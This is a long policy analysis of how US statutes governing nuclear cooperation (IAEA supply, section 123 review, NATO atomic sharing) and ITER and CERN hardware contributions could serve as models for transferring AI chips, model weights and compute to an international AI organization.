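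While the talks continued, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the federal government the owner of all fissionable material in the country and banned its export. But the act provided that any later treaty, or agreement approved by Congress, would override any of its rules that conflicted. The Baruch Plan could therefore have overridden the export ban. Congress kept this provision when it rewrote the act in 1954, and it is still in the U.S. Code under the heading *Effect of international arrangements*.

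Under the 1994 WTO statute, by contrast, federal law prevails when it conflicts with the WTO agreements. Partner governments would prefer the nuclear rule for an AI charter, but American developers would prefer the WTO rule because they would have to read only American law to know what they could train.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. This was more modest than the Baruch Plan. The 1954 act made it possible through a section titled *International atomic pool* in the U.S. Code, which let the President enter an arrangement with a group of nations for nonmilitary cooperation. That section did not authorize shipments by itself. Each supply relationship also needed an "agreement for cooperation" that met the conditions in section 123.

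### The 1957 act

Congress passed the IAEA Participation Act (*Public Law 85-177*) in August 1957, after the United States had joined the agency by treaty. The act let the Atomic Energy Commission, which then managed federal nuclear material, distribute 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to the IAEA. The Commission could also match the combined amount that all other members had made available by July 1, 1960. Any further distribution required new authorization from Congress.

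The IAEA had to pay at least the price that the Commission published for American customers buying nuclear material. The Commission could give material away for research or medical therapy, up to $50,000 worth a year for a group of nations. The President had to report to Congress at least once a year on the agency's work and American participation in it. American delegates had to vote as the President instructed, and the Senate had to consent to the appointment of the main representative and the deputy.

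Congress also planned for changes to the IAEA's founding statute, which other members could amend over American objections. If they did and the Senate formally refused its consent, the President's authority to send delegates and pay dues would end, except as needed to settle debts and leave. The termination clause did not list the section authorizing the supply of uranium, so that authority would not have ended.

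The example charter would also need a termination clause, but for a different reason. The United States would have enough votes to block any amendment, so the greater risk for Congress is that the President's delegate would vote for one Congress had never seen.

### How Congress reviews a transfer

Congress tightened section 123 in 1978. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2024), an agreement must now meet nine nonproliferation criteria, and the President must send it to Congress with an unclassified assessment of the risks. The President first consults the two foreign affairs committees for at least 30 days of session. Congress then has another 60 days to pass a joint resolution against the agreement if it covers reactors above five thermal megawatts, or 30 days for smaller reactors.

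Long recesses do not count toward these periods, so they can last much longer than their stated length. President Obama sent Congress a 40-year extension of the American agreement with the IAEA on January 29, 2014 (Congressional Record, *Third Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation*, 2014). The extension took effect 128 days later, on June 6 (IAEA, *Third Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation*, 2014). Such a delay hardly matters for an agreement that now runs for 95 years, but an AI developer may release a better model in that time.

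Section 54, the part of the act on supplying material abroad, contains a mistake that an AI statute should not copy. Since 1974 the U.S. Code's *Foreign distribution of special nuclear material* has let the executive supply more than the original ceiling unless both houses pass a concurrent resolution against it within 60 days, which does not go to the President for signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overrule the executive without presenting a bill to the President, so this congressional veto is almost certainly invalid. Congress corrected the same mistake in section 123 in 1985 by requiring a joint resolution, but section 54 still has the old wording.

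A joint resolution to block a President's transfer is valid but difficult to use. The President would presumably veto it, and Congress would then need two thirds of both houses to override the veto. A waiting period therefore gives Congress time to protest but little power to stop the transfer. Section 123 has a stronger rule for agreements that the President exempts from any of the nine criteria. They cannot take effect until Congress passes a joint resolution approving them. That rule would be sensible for the most capable AI models, with a waiting period for older ones.

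### What the United States supplied

The United States signed its supply agreement with the IAEA on May 11, 1959. The same day, the Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms of nuclear material and Britain offered 20. The United States matched those offers with another 70 kilograms, so the IAEA could draw on 5,140 kilograms, nearly 99% of it American. All three countries' documents are in the IAEA's *The Texts of Three Agreements for the Supply of Materials* (1959).

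The offer was much larger than early demand. By July 1957 Eisenhower had made 50,000 kilograms of uranium-235 available for reactors abroad, ten times the basic offer to the IAEA, and other governments could get it directly from Washington. Fischer, who was an IAEA official for more than twenty years, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the United States, by promoting these direct deals, "bypassed the organization that it had done so much to create". Eisenhower had also expected nuclear material to be scarce, but by 1957 there was a glut, as Fischer recalled in *Looking back*, so an agency store would have had few customers.

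Most of the supplies that did go through the IAEA were for research reactors, and some were for power reactors. Obama's message to Congress describes these uses but gives no total for deliveries. Individual contracts could be very small. The IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance to Yugoslavia* (1975) records an arrangement for up to 4,800 grams of uranium-235, about a thousandth of the American offer.

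The IAEA eventually got its own fuel store, but by a different route. After 2003, several governments proposed ways to guarantee fuel to countries whose suppliers might cut them off for political reasons. The International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* (2010) notes that the agency's board had actively considered only two of these plans, a Russian reserve at Angarsk and a bank held by the IAEA.

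The IAEA's uranium bank is at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. It can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for power reactors but not for bombs. According to Enerdata's *IAEA and Kazakhstan agreed build low enriched uranium bank*, this is enough to run one 1,000-megawatt reactor. A country can buy from the bank only if it can't get fuel on the market.

The bank cost donors about $150 million. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States gave almost $50 million, and the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kazakhstan also contributed. The IAEA bought the uranium from commercial suppliers and received it in 2019.

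The American contribution was cash, so Congress had to appropriate money but did not have to authorize a gift of federal uranium. An AI organization could buy chips in the same way if manufacturers had any to spare and export rules allowed it. A frontier model would be harder to buy because developers rarely sell the weights of their best models.

### Who owned the uranium

By law, the federal government owned all special nuclear material in the United States until 1964, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Domestic distribution of special nuclear material*. This material consists of plutonium and certain kinds of enriched uranium.

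Under the 1959 agreement, the United States continued to own and hold the 5,000 kilograms of uranium. When the IAEA asked for some, the two sides had to agree on the price, form and delivery dates. The United States could ship the uranium directly to the country with the reactor, so the agency never had to take possession of it. Some customers bought the uranium and others leased it. The United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1966) lists a lease of enriched uranium to Uruguay, under which the United States would have remained the owner.

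The IAEA guaranteed that nobody would use the material for weapons or any other military purpose. At first it could do little to verify this, because it was still developing its inspection system. During the 1960s, the agency took over many inspections from the supplying countries. An AI organization would have the same problem if it promised to keep a model away from armed forces before anyone knew how to check whether they were using it.

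The conditions later became much stricter. Under the IAEA's *Second Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation* (1980), a country that receives American material needs American consent to pass it on or reprocess it. The conditions also cover any special nuclear material produced with what the United States supplied, "including subsequent generations". If a country without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or refuses inspections, the United States can stop cooperating with it and demand the material back.

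The original agreement ran for twenty years and did not expressly let the United States stop supplying the IAEA itself, though in practice the United States could fail to agree on the next delivery. The other two suppliers were more careful to secure a way out. Britain could withdraw its offer at the end of any year after 1960, and the Soviet Union could leave its agreement on a year's notice.

### Clauses for chips and weights

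An AI statute could adapt these provisions as follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Technique | Nuclear version | Clause for an AI statute |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | The Commission may distribute uranium to the IAEA | "The Secretary may transfer the assets listed in Schedule A to the Organization and to no other body." |
| Ceiling on chips | 5,000 kilograms, plus matching amounts | "The Organization may hold no more American chips at one time than equal 20,000 H100s in total computing power. No lease may exceed three years." |
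| Ceiling on weights | None | "The Organization may keep two copies of each listed model, at sites the Secretary has approved." |
| Peaceful use | No weapons or other military purpose | "The Organization shall not use the assets, or let others use them, for any military purpose." |
| Derived material | Later generations of nuclear material | "These conditions also apply to any model the Organization trains from a listed model's weights or on its outputs." |
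| Review by Congress | 30 days of consultation, then 30 or 60 more | "Sixty calendar days before a transfer, the President shall report its terms to Congress. A model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP also requires a joint resolution of approval." |
| Right to stop supply | The United States may end cooperation with a country that breaks the rules | "The President shall suspend transfers and remote access if the Organization refuses an inspection or cannot account for a copy." |
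| Changes to the charter | Authority to participate ends if the Senate rejects an amendment | "All authority under this Act, including authority to transfer assets, ends 90 days after any charter amendment that Congress has not approved." |

The ceiling on chips needs a time limit because chips, unlike reactor fuel, can be reused for another training run. At full speed, 20,000 H100s would take about 19 months to reach the charter's limit of 10^27 FLOP, so a three-year lease would allow almost two runs of that size.

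The clause on derived models is probably the hardest to enforce. Nuclear engineers can use a reactor's fuel and operating records to estimate how much plutonium it has made. Proving that one model was trained on another's outputs may be much harder, especially if the developer mixed those outputs with other data. The organization would have to keep training records and let inspectors see them.

The liability term in the 1959 agreement is also worth copying. The United States did not promise that its material would suit any particular use, and the IAEA or the receiving country took responsibility for its use. Without a similar clause, the international AI body might try to make the United States pay for damage caused by an American model.

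### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors can compare the uranium a country received with what it still has and what its reactors have used. If several kilograms are missing, inspectors should eventually find the shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing, so even a strict limit of two copies depends on good security and honest records.

The United States could avoid much of this problem by copying the 1959 rule that it would keep the uranium until the IAEA needed it. The weights would stay in an American data center, and the organization would get a fixed amount of computing time to run the model remotely. Computing time is more like fuel than the weights are, because it can be measured, it runs out, and the United States can stop supplying it. But the organization would then be a customer of the United States, while the other founding members of the example charter expect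 to be part owners.

The nuclear agreement also mainly covered fuel, not the most sensitive technology. It generally limited the fuel's enrichment to 20%, well below what bomb makers prefer, though research reactors could get more highly enriched fuel. Obama noted in his message that the agreement still did not permit transfers of secret nuclear weapons data or sensitive facilities such as enrichment plants. Sharing nuclear secrets with NATO required separate legal authority. A frontier model is arguably more like an enrichment plant than the uranium it enriches, because the organization could use the model to help build the next one. The 1957 act is therefore better support for supplying chips, or access to an older model, than for handing over the newest weights.

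Direct deals could weaken an AI organization as they weakened the IAEA. If Britain or Japan could get an American model directly from the US government, it would have less reason to pay for a share in the organization or accept its limits. Congress could require the government to offer its models to founding members only through the organization, with exceptions for defense and safety testing. The 1957 act contained no such rule, and a president might resist one because direct deals are useful in diplomacy.

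The IAEA also never gained control of the American nuclear program. The United States kept its enrichment plants and weapons, and the agency's board could not tell the country what to build. The example charter would let an international body decide who develops AGI and when to release it. This is closer to the Baruch Plan, which Congress never had to vote on.

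## Clearing secret and export-controlled AI information

Even if Congress gave an international organization full ownership of a frontier model, much of the organization's staff could still be barred from seeing the weights, because American law treats ownership of a secret and permission to read it separately. Four sets of rules could apply: classification, the policy on disclosing military secrets to foreigners, export controls, and the Atomic Energy Act. As of early December 2026, no federal rule seems to require a clearance or a license simply because a file contains frontier model weights. But officials could impose most of these restrictions within days, and a president cannot simply waive those under the Atomic Energy Act.

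### Secrets the government can declare

President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 still appears to govern classification. Under the order, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, officials can classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as technology related to national security or the vulnerabilities of important systems, and its release must be likely to cause damage. A private company's model weights usually don't meet the first condition. If the government took over the company, officials could classify its weights, its training methods and the security designs of its data centers. Anyone who wanted to see them would then have to hold a clearance, sign a secrecy agreement and need the information for their work.

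A model's test results could be classified even if its weights are not. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified process to measure what AI models can do in cyberattacks. A partner government might therefore receive a model without the American findings on how dangerous it is.

Releasing classified military information to foreigners requires a further decision under the National Disclosure Policy. This policy sets the highest classification level that each country may receive in each subject category, and a committee led by the Defense Department considers exceptions. The release must fit American foreign policy and military aims and clearly benefit the United States. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does, and should get no more than it needs.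 Under the policy, officials must also avoid giving foreign governments a false impression that a release is coming. American negotiators should therefore get approval before promising classified weights in a draft charter.

The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, restricts some information without an official having to classify it first. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. The government does not have to own the data. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar information.

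Ordinary model weights are not data about nuclear weapons. But if a weapons laboratory trained a model on secret bomb designs, and a user could extract those designs, the Energy Department would probably treat the weights as Restricted Data. It is less clear how the department would treat a commercial model that derived similar details from public sources.

### Export rules on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration created ECCN 4E091, the first export classification for model weights. It covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, it exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the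 rule. The formal repeal, which removed the classification for weights, took effect only on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, from the license requirement for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions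 on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

The June 12 letter was legally doubtful because it treated sending prompts to a model as an export. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests it may lack that power now. But these doubts would not help a partner that wants the weights themselves. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that ordinary use of a model probably releases no technology, while access to its weights probably does.

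Who sends the weights also matters, because the export regulations have an exception for shipments by a federal agency under a lawful government program with an international organization. If Congress authorized the transfer and an agency delivered the weights, the exception would probably apply. It might not cover the company hired under the example charter to develop AGI, whose engineers would send new versions abroad every week. Classification would complicate this further, because classified technical data generally falls under the State Department's arms export rules, which are stricter than Commerce's.

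| Rules | What they reach now | Who can approve sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Weights, training methods and security designs, if the government owns or controls them and an official classifies them | The agency that classified them |
| National Disclosure Policy | The same information, if it is military | The military agency within set limits, otherwise a committee |
| Export controls | No listing for weights, but a letter can restrict a particular model; some technical information on chips and security needs a license | The Commerce Department |
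| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear data only, including any that a model contains | The President, under an agreement that Congress has reviewed |

### How NATO shares atomic secrets

The president's power to share ordinary secrets comes mainly from the Constitution, as the Supreme Court suggested in a 1988 case about security clearances. Presidents have used it to exchange military plans and intelligence with NATO allies without a statute for each exchange. They could not share atomic information this way, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted it. The act largely ended the wartime exchange with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. It also caused trouble for NATO, which was planning to defend Europe partly with American nuclear weapons, because allied officers could be told little about them.

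In February 1954, President Eisenhower asked Congress to relax the law, and it did so that summer. Section 144 of the new act allowed the Defense Department to share Restricted Data with another country or with "a regional defense organization" to which the United States belonged. Allies could learn enough to make defense plans, train their forces and judge what an enemy's nuclear weapons could do. This included a bomb's size, weight and effects, but not important details of its nuclear parts. NATO's members signed an agreement on these terms in 1955. In 1958, Congress widened section 144 to cover information needed to make allied aircraft and missiles compatible with American warheads. A broader NATO agreement replaced the first one in 1964.

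The President must find that this kind of sharing will promote the common defense without unreasonable risk, and that the ally is making a substantial contribution to mutual defense. The agreement then goes to Congress, which today has 60 days of session to pass a joint resolution against it. Once the agreement is in force, the Defense and Energy departments review what to release.

NATO marks the documents ATOMAL, in addition to their ordinary classification. Readers need a clearance from their own government, a special briefing and a job that requires the information. Separate registries record where each document is, and no one may pass it to a country outside the agreement without permission. Newer NATO members have had to join the 1964 agreement separately to get access, and presidents have resubmitted the agreement to Congress before extending it to them.

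The NATO arrangement is a good model for an AI statute because it separates membership of the organization from access to its secrets. It is weaker evidence that the same safeguards would protect model weights. NATO planners mostly need facts about weapons, and knowing a warhead's yield does not enable an officer to build one, but anyone who obtains the weights has a working model.

### Organizations with staff from many countries

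Governments share less with the United Nations and the IAEA, whose employees come from rival countries as well as allies. A 1996 statute bars American agencies from giving intelligence to the UN or its affiliates unless the President certifies to Congress that procedures are in place to protect sources and methods, or waives this requirement in the national interest. The United States decides case by case what intelligence to share, and UN and IAEA staff cannot demand more. In 1993, for example, it let the IAEA's board see satellite photographs of North Korean nuclear sites.

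From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing its secret shape or composition. A detector would measure the plutonium inside a closed container, and a computer would show the inspector only a green or red light. The parties never put the system into regular use. An AI organization could similarly let inspectors run approved tests on a model and see only the results, but such limited results would not satisfy a government that expected to be part owner of the model.

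### The nine founders

The founders in the example charter are friendly countries. Forethought chose the five mainly English-speaking founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four founders also have security agreements with the United States, but none of these arrangements was written for frontier models. If officials had classified the weights as military information, they would have to approve release to each of the eight foreign governments.

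Refusing release to one founder could stop delivery of the weights to the whole organization. Suppose the United States approved release to every founder except South Korea. The organization could not show the weights to its South Korean staff, but the draft has no rules on clearances and no way to deny access to a founder's employees. American officials could not hand over the weights until the members agreed on such rules, even if Congress had already approved and funded the transfer.

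Restricted Data would be a worse obstacle. An AI organization is not a regional defense organization, and four of the nine founders are not in NATO, so neither section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act nor the NATO agreement would cover the whole project. The best solution would be to deliver a model trained without the nuclear data. Otherwise the charter would have to expressly permit the disclosure and would need approval from the Senate or both houses of Congress, since a later treaty or approved agreement overrides conflicting parts of the Act.

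Clearing staff would also be difficult. NATO relies on each country to clear its own citizens, and the founders could do the same, but many AI researchers are citizens of other countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American labs were born abroad. Secrecy rules would exclude a smaller share, because some of these people have since become American citizens. Foreign citizens normally cannot get a full American clearance. In rare cases they can get limited access, which goes no higher than Secret. If officials classified a model as Top Secret, they could therefore lock out some of the people who built it.

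Splitting the encrypted weights among the founders helps with export law. The Commerce Department does not treat sending unclassified technology as an export if strong encryption protects it from sender to recipient and nobody stores it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. The project would need export permission before handing over the key, because that counts as an export. Classified weights would also need disclosure approval.

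The plan has two weaknesses. The first is that any six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights, so six foreign governments could decrypt an American model over US objections. The Pentagon would probably refuse to release a secret on those terms. A US veto over decryption would solve this, and the United States still couldn't seize the model alone because it would need five other founders to decrypt the weights. But the veto would also let the United States stop the other founders from decrypting them. The second weakness is that computers normally have to decrypt weights to use them. Half of the project's compute would be outside the United States, so unencrypted weights would be in the memory of chips in Japan or Germany whenever the model ran there.

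Clearing information for countries that join later is harder still. The draft treaty would admit any country willing to pay and follow the rules unless a two-thirds vote kept it out. China could join on those terms, and depending on how the votes are counted, the United States might not be able to block it alone. The November 2026 export rule would also require a license for advanced chips in any data center that gave companies headquartered in China more computing power than roughly 760 H100s, based on the threshold Morrison Foerster gives. A statute should follow the NATO example and require a new decision, reported to Congress, before any later member gets access to American model weights.

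### When a copy cannot be recalled

These permissions control the first transfer but do much less to control later ones. A government can revoke a clearance or cancel a license, but neither will delete a stolen file. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public. One careless or disloyal employee in any of nine countries could therefore undo years of security work by leaking the weights.

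The best reply is for the United States to keep the weights, as it did with the uranium it promised the IAEA, and let the organization use the model remotely. American developers already sell remote access, as Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. A member could still train its own model on the answers. After the Anthropic letter, partners also have good reason to worry that access could end suddenly, so the charter should require notice and a vote of the founders before anyone cuts off a member in good standing.

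If partners insist on having the weights, the organization could keep them in secure facilities with very slow outgoing connections. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. Sending that over a line limited to one megabit per second would take about three months, but the same line could carry about 20,000 words of answers every second. Guards would still have to stop people from leaving with the weights on a drive.

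The United States could also release models in stages. Foreign experts would first test a model in an American facility, then use it remotely, and receive the weights only later. A sensible trigger for the last stage could be taken from the repealed 2025 rule, which exempted closed models once a more powerful model had been published. A leak at that point would do little harm, because anyone could already download something better. But the other founders would never receive the weights of the best model, and some might decide that the arrangement was not worth giving up their own training runs.

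## Contributing hardware: the ITER and CERN methods

A data center is easier to share than a model, because it contains no secret weights until someone loads them. Governments have also long given equipment to international research organizations. At ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, members supply most of the machine as finished parts and get a fixed credit for each part, whatever it cost to make. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, the United States supplied $531 million worth of goods and services for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) without becoming a member. Congress could authorize either method for AI chips. But fixed credits would work badly for chips, which lose value quickly, and the United States would probably do better to keep its computers and promise the organization time on them.

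### How ITER's members pay in parts

The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States founded ITER under a 2006 treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). Members can contribute equipment, staff and cash. Europe, as host, took on about 45.5% of construction and each of the others about 9.1%, according to the ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie*. About 90% of the total comes as equipment and services.

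One reason for this arrangement is that each member's companies learn to build fusion equipment, as the ITER Organization points out. It is also popular at home. US ITER's *Project Update* (2026) reports that more than 800 companies in 46 states have contributed, and sending money to France instead would have had less support in Congress.

Each member has a domestic agency that orders and delivers the parts. The American one is a project office at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It signs a contract called a procurement arrangement for each group of parts. The same part can cost far more to make in one country than in another, so the ITER Organization values parts in its own unit of account instead of dollars or euros.

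Minihane's *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (2012) covers two American instruments for measuring the plasma and the structure that holds them, with a total value of about 4,455 ITER units. It works as follows:

1. The United States earns credit as it reaches agreed milestones. ITER has 45 days to refuse a request for credit, and silence counts as approval.
2. The United States bears the risk of loss until the parts reach the site. Ownership and risk pass to ITER on delivery, after a preliminary acceptance.
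3. The United States must still repair manufacturing faults for two years, or until the reactor first produces plasma if that comes sooner.
4. If the United States cannot deliver and the two sides cannot agree on a recovery plan, ITER may buy the parts itself and charge the United States what they actually cost.

The two-year limit looks short for a project as slow as ITER. Commissioning should start sometime after 2033, so the warranty on a part delivered on these terms in 2026 would expire years earlier.

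Because the credit is fixed, each member pays for overruns on its own parts and keeps any savings. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 let the secretary of energy negotiate American participation only if the United States would not be responsible for overruns on parts made in other countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), the act also required full access to the data, a role in all collective decisions, and a share of the high-technology manufacturing at least proportionate to the American contribution. A 2020 amendment authorized the Energy Department to carry out American responsibilities under the agreement.

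The Department of Energy buys ITER's parts in order to hand them over, so it never has to declare them surplus. *Fusion Energy Sciences*, the department's budget request for fiscal year 2027, states that ITER "will not be a DOE asset". Congress could copy this approach in an AI statute by appropriating money for new chips for an AI organization, which would be simpler than finding authority to give away chips that federal agencies still want.

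ITER's founding agreement also excuses members from transferring equipment or technology if their own export-control laws forbid it. If the example charter had the same clause, the United States could avoid delivering chips by tightening its export rules. A fair version would require a member that blocks its own delivery to pay the value in cash.

### What the American share has cost

In 2005 the Energy Department expected the American contribution to cost $1.122 billion and be complete in 2013, according to GAO. By 2013 the estimate was $3.915 billion, with completion in 2023. The current estimate is $6.5 billion, nearly six times the first, and the department does not expect to finish until late 2039. Much of the added cost and time came from delays and management problems at ITER itself. The protection Congress asked for in 2005 is therefore limited, because although the United States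 does not pay for another member's overruns, its own costs rise when another member's delay prolongs its work.

Congress has also been an unreliable source of money. The ITER agreement entered into force in October 2007. Two months later Congress cut the $160 million planned for that fiscal year to an amount worth about $37 million in 2023 dollars. Recent budgets have been shrinking again:

| Fiscal year | US funding for ITER | Of which cash for the ITER Organization |
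|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $200 million | $56 million |
| 2026 | $170.7 million | None |
| 2027 (requested) | $77.5 million | None |

By February 2026 the American share of the work on ITER was a little over 54% complete. If Congress grants the 2027 request, the United States will still have about $3.1 billion to pay. Finishing on time would then require roughly $260 million a year, while funding at the requested rate would stretch the work over about 40 years. The Department of Energy says it is reassessing how ITER fits into American fusion strategy.

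When money is short, the United States cuts its cash contributions to ITER first, presumably because they support fewer American jobs than hardware contributions do. But ITER uses the cash to pay its staff and assemble the parts that all members contribute. An AI organization would have the same problem if its members delivered chips and then stopped paying for electricity.

### The CERN agreements

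The United States has had observer status at CERN since the December 1997 council session at which it agreed to help build the LHC, according to CERN. Congress had canceled the United States' own collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, about four years earlier. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1997) reported that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would supply $531 million in goods and services, about $200 million of it for the accelerator and the rest for its detectors.

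The United States contributed about 9% of the $5.89 billion LHC project, almost the same as its share of ITER, but with a much better result. It finished its contribution on budget and ahead of schedule, according to SSTI, a group that follows science and technology policy.

The United States promised ITER particular parts, so it has to keep paying until they are finished. But it promised CERN parts worth a fixed sum, so in principle a rise in costs would have meant fewer parts instead of a larger bill. A promise in dollars is easier for Congress to accept, but it leaves the organization to find any parts the money doesn't cover. The LHC also used more familiar technology than ITER, so the form of the promise can't explain all of the difference between the two projects.

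Ownership at CERN depends on the equipment. Institutes that supply parts of a detector generally keep title to them, while CERN can in practice use the magnets built into the accelerator for as long as the accelerator runs. No one seems to have disputed this, probably because an LHC magnet is of little use anywhere else.

The *Co-operation Agreement concerning Scientific and Technical Co-operation in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2015) between DOE, NSF and CERN made the relationship reciprocal, so that CERN could also take part in American projects. It has no general rule on title and leaves the "transfer and use of materials" to a separate protocol for each project. It renews automatically every five years unless one side gives six months' notice. The 1997 agreement and its protocols remain in force alongside it.

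The 2015 agreement also makes all cooperation "subject to the availability of appropriated and other funds". The ITER agreement has no such clause. An American administration would want one in an AI charter so that it could miss a payment without breaking the charter. The other founders would have given up their own large training runs, so they should resist the clause or at least ask for the right to resume training if payments stop.

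### Magnets and chips

The parts for ITER and the LHC have only one possible use. CERN and DOE's *Implementing Arrangement to the Accelerator Protocol* (2002), a delivery schedule, assigns American magnets to particular places in the ring. One set, due on December 19, 2003, was for the left side of the eighth point where the LHC's beams can cross. The United States had no reason to keep those magnets for itself, and CERN could not have diverted them to a weapons program.

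Chips differ from ITER's equipment in two ways. A government that delays delivering a cluster can use it for its own models in the meantime, and once the organization has the cluster, the organization can switch it from approved research to forbidden work in an afternoon. ITER's members promise to use its equipment only for peaceful purposes, but checking compliance with the same promise about chips would require much closer inspection.

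Chips have two advantages over magnets as contributions. A missing magnet can stop an accelerator, but a missing cluster only slows training, and the organization can rent a replacement. Chips also have a market price, so an AI organization could look up what a cluster would cost on the day it arrived. ITER needed an artificial unit to value contributions because nobody sells reactor magnets of that size.

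### A cluster that arrives late

Suppose the United States promises the example charter's organization a cluster, and the members credit it at $10 billion when they sign. It arrives two years late. Four assumptions keep the arithmetic simple:

- $10 billion was a fair estimate of the price on the original delivery date.
- The cluster contains the chips the United States originally promised.
- The United States holds 52% of the equity and other members hold all of the remaining 48%.
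- The cost of buying the same computing power falls by a constant percentage each year. Nobody can know this rate in advance, so the table tries three.

Under fixed credits, the United States still gets $10 billion in credit, and the organization gets a cluster it could have bought for much less. All the shareholders bear that loss in proportion to their equity. Under market valuation, the United States gets credit only for what the cluster is worth on arrival and must make up the difference.

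| Yearly fall in price | Value on arrival | Total loss | Fixed credit: US bears | Fixed credit: others bear | Market valuation: US bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $5.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.1 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 40% | $3.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.1 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $3.9 billion | $3.6 billion | $7.5 billion |

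In the middle row, fixed credits shift $3.1 billion of the cost of an American delay onto other countries. They can also make delay profitable. If the contract specifies an amount of computing power instead of a type of chip, the United States could wait two years, buy newer chips for $3.6 billion, and still collect $10 billion of credit. At ITER, a slow supplier is worse off under the same rule because parts have tended to get more expensive.

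The credits affect control as well as money, because votes in the example charter follow equity. If the United States owed $520 billion of a $1 trillion project, the others paid in full, and votes followed actual contributions, the United States would lose its majority by falling more than $40 billion short. Seven late clusters like the one in the middle row would create a shortfall that large, but fixed credits would not reflect it.

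Neither method makes up for the lost time. Ignoring the cost of buildings and power, $10 billion would buy about 333,000 H100s at $30,000 each. Running at full speed, they would reach the charter's limit of 10^27 FLOP in about five weeks, so a two-year delay would mean about 20 fewer training runs of that size for the organization.

Under pure market valuation, a member could deliver on time and still lose credit because a new chip had come out the week before. A better rule would fix the value for the promised delivery date and reduce it only if the hardware arrived late. With prices falling 40% a year, the credit would shrink by about 4% for each month of delay. It would stop shrinking if the organization caused the delay, for example because its building was not ready. The organization could also rent computing power elsewhere and charge the late member for it.

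### Four ways to contribute compute

The United States could give the organization title to chips, lend them, reserve time on computers it keeps, or pay cash.

| Method | Control | Security | Repair | Annual funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The organization decides how to use the chips | The organization guards them | The organization pays once the warranty ends | Congress can pay for the chips in a single year, but someone must fund their operation |
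| Loan | The United States can take the chips back when the loan ends | The organization guards them, and the United States can demand inspections | The loan agreement has to settle who pays | Little after the purchase, unless the lender also pays for repairs |
| Computing time | The United States runs the machines and could cut off access | The United States guards them, and other members must trust it not to look at their work | The United States pays | Congress must fund electricity and staff every year |
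| Cash | The organization buys what it wants | The organization guards what it buys | The organization pays | Every payment needs an appropriation |

Transferring title to the hardware is best for the other founders, especially if the organization's property also has legal immunities like ITER's. A loan protects the American interest in the hardware, but the United States would get back old chips without the weights the organization had trained on them. Cash avoids arguments over valuation and lets the organization buy the newest chips, but at ITER the United States has been quicker to stop paying cash than to stop its other contributions.

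Governments have started to consider sharing computing time. In September 2026, American and British fusion laboratories signed a declaration of intent to explore linking two AI supercomputers, according to nuclear-news' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026). The British machine has £45 million of government backing, and the American one cost $13 million. Both would train the same AI models, without either country having to give the other a computer. This is only a plan, and the machines are tiny by frontier AI standards, but the method could work on a larger scale.

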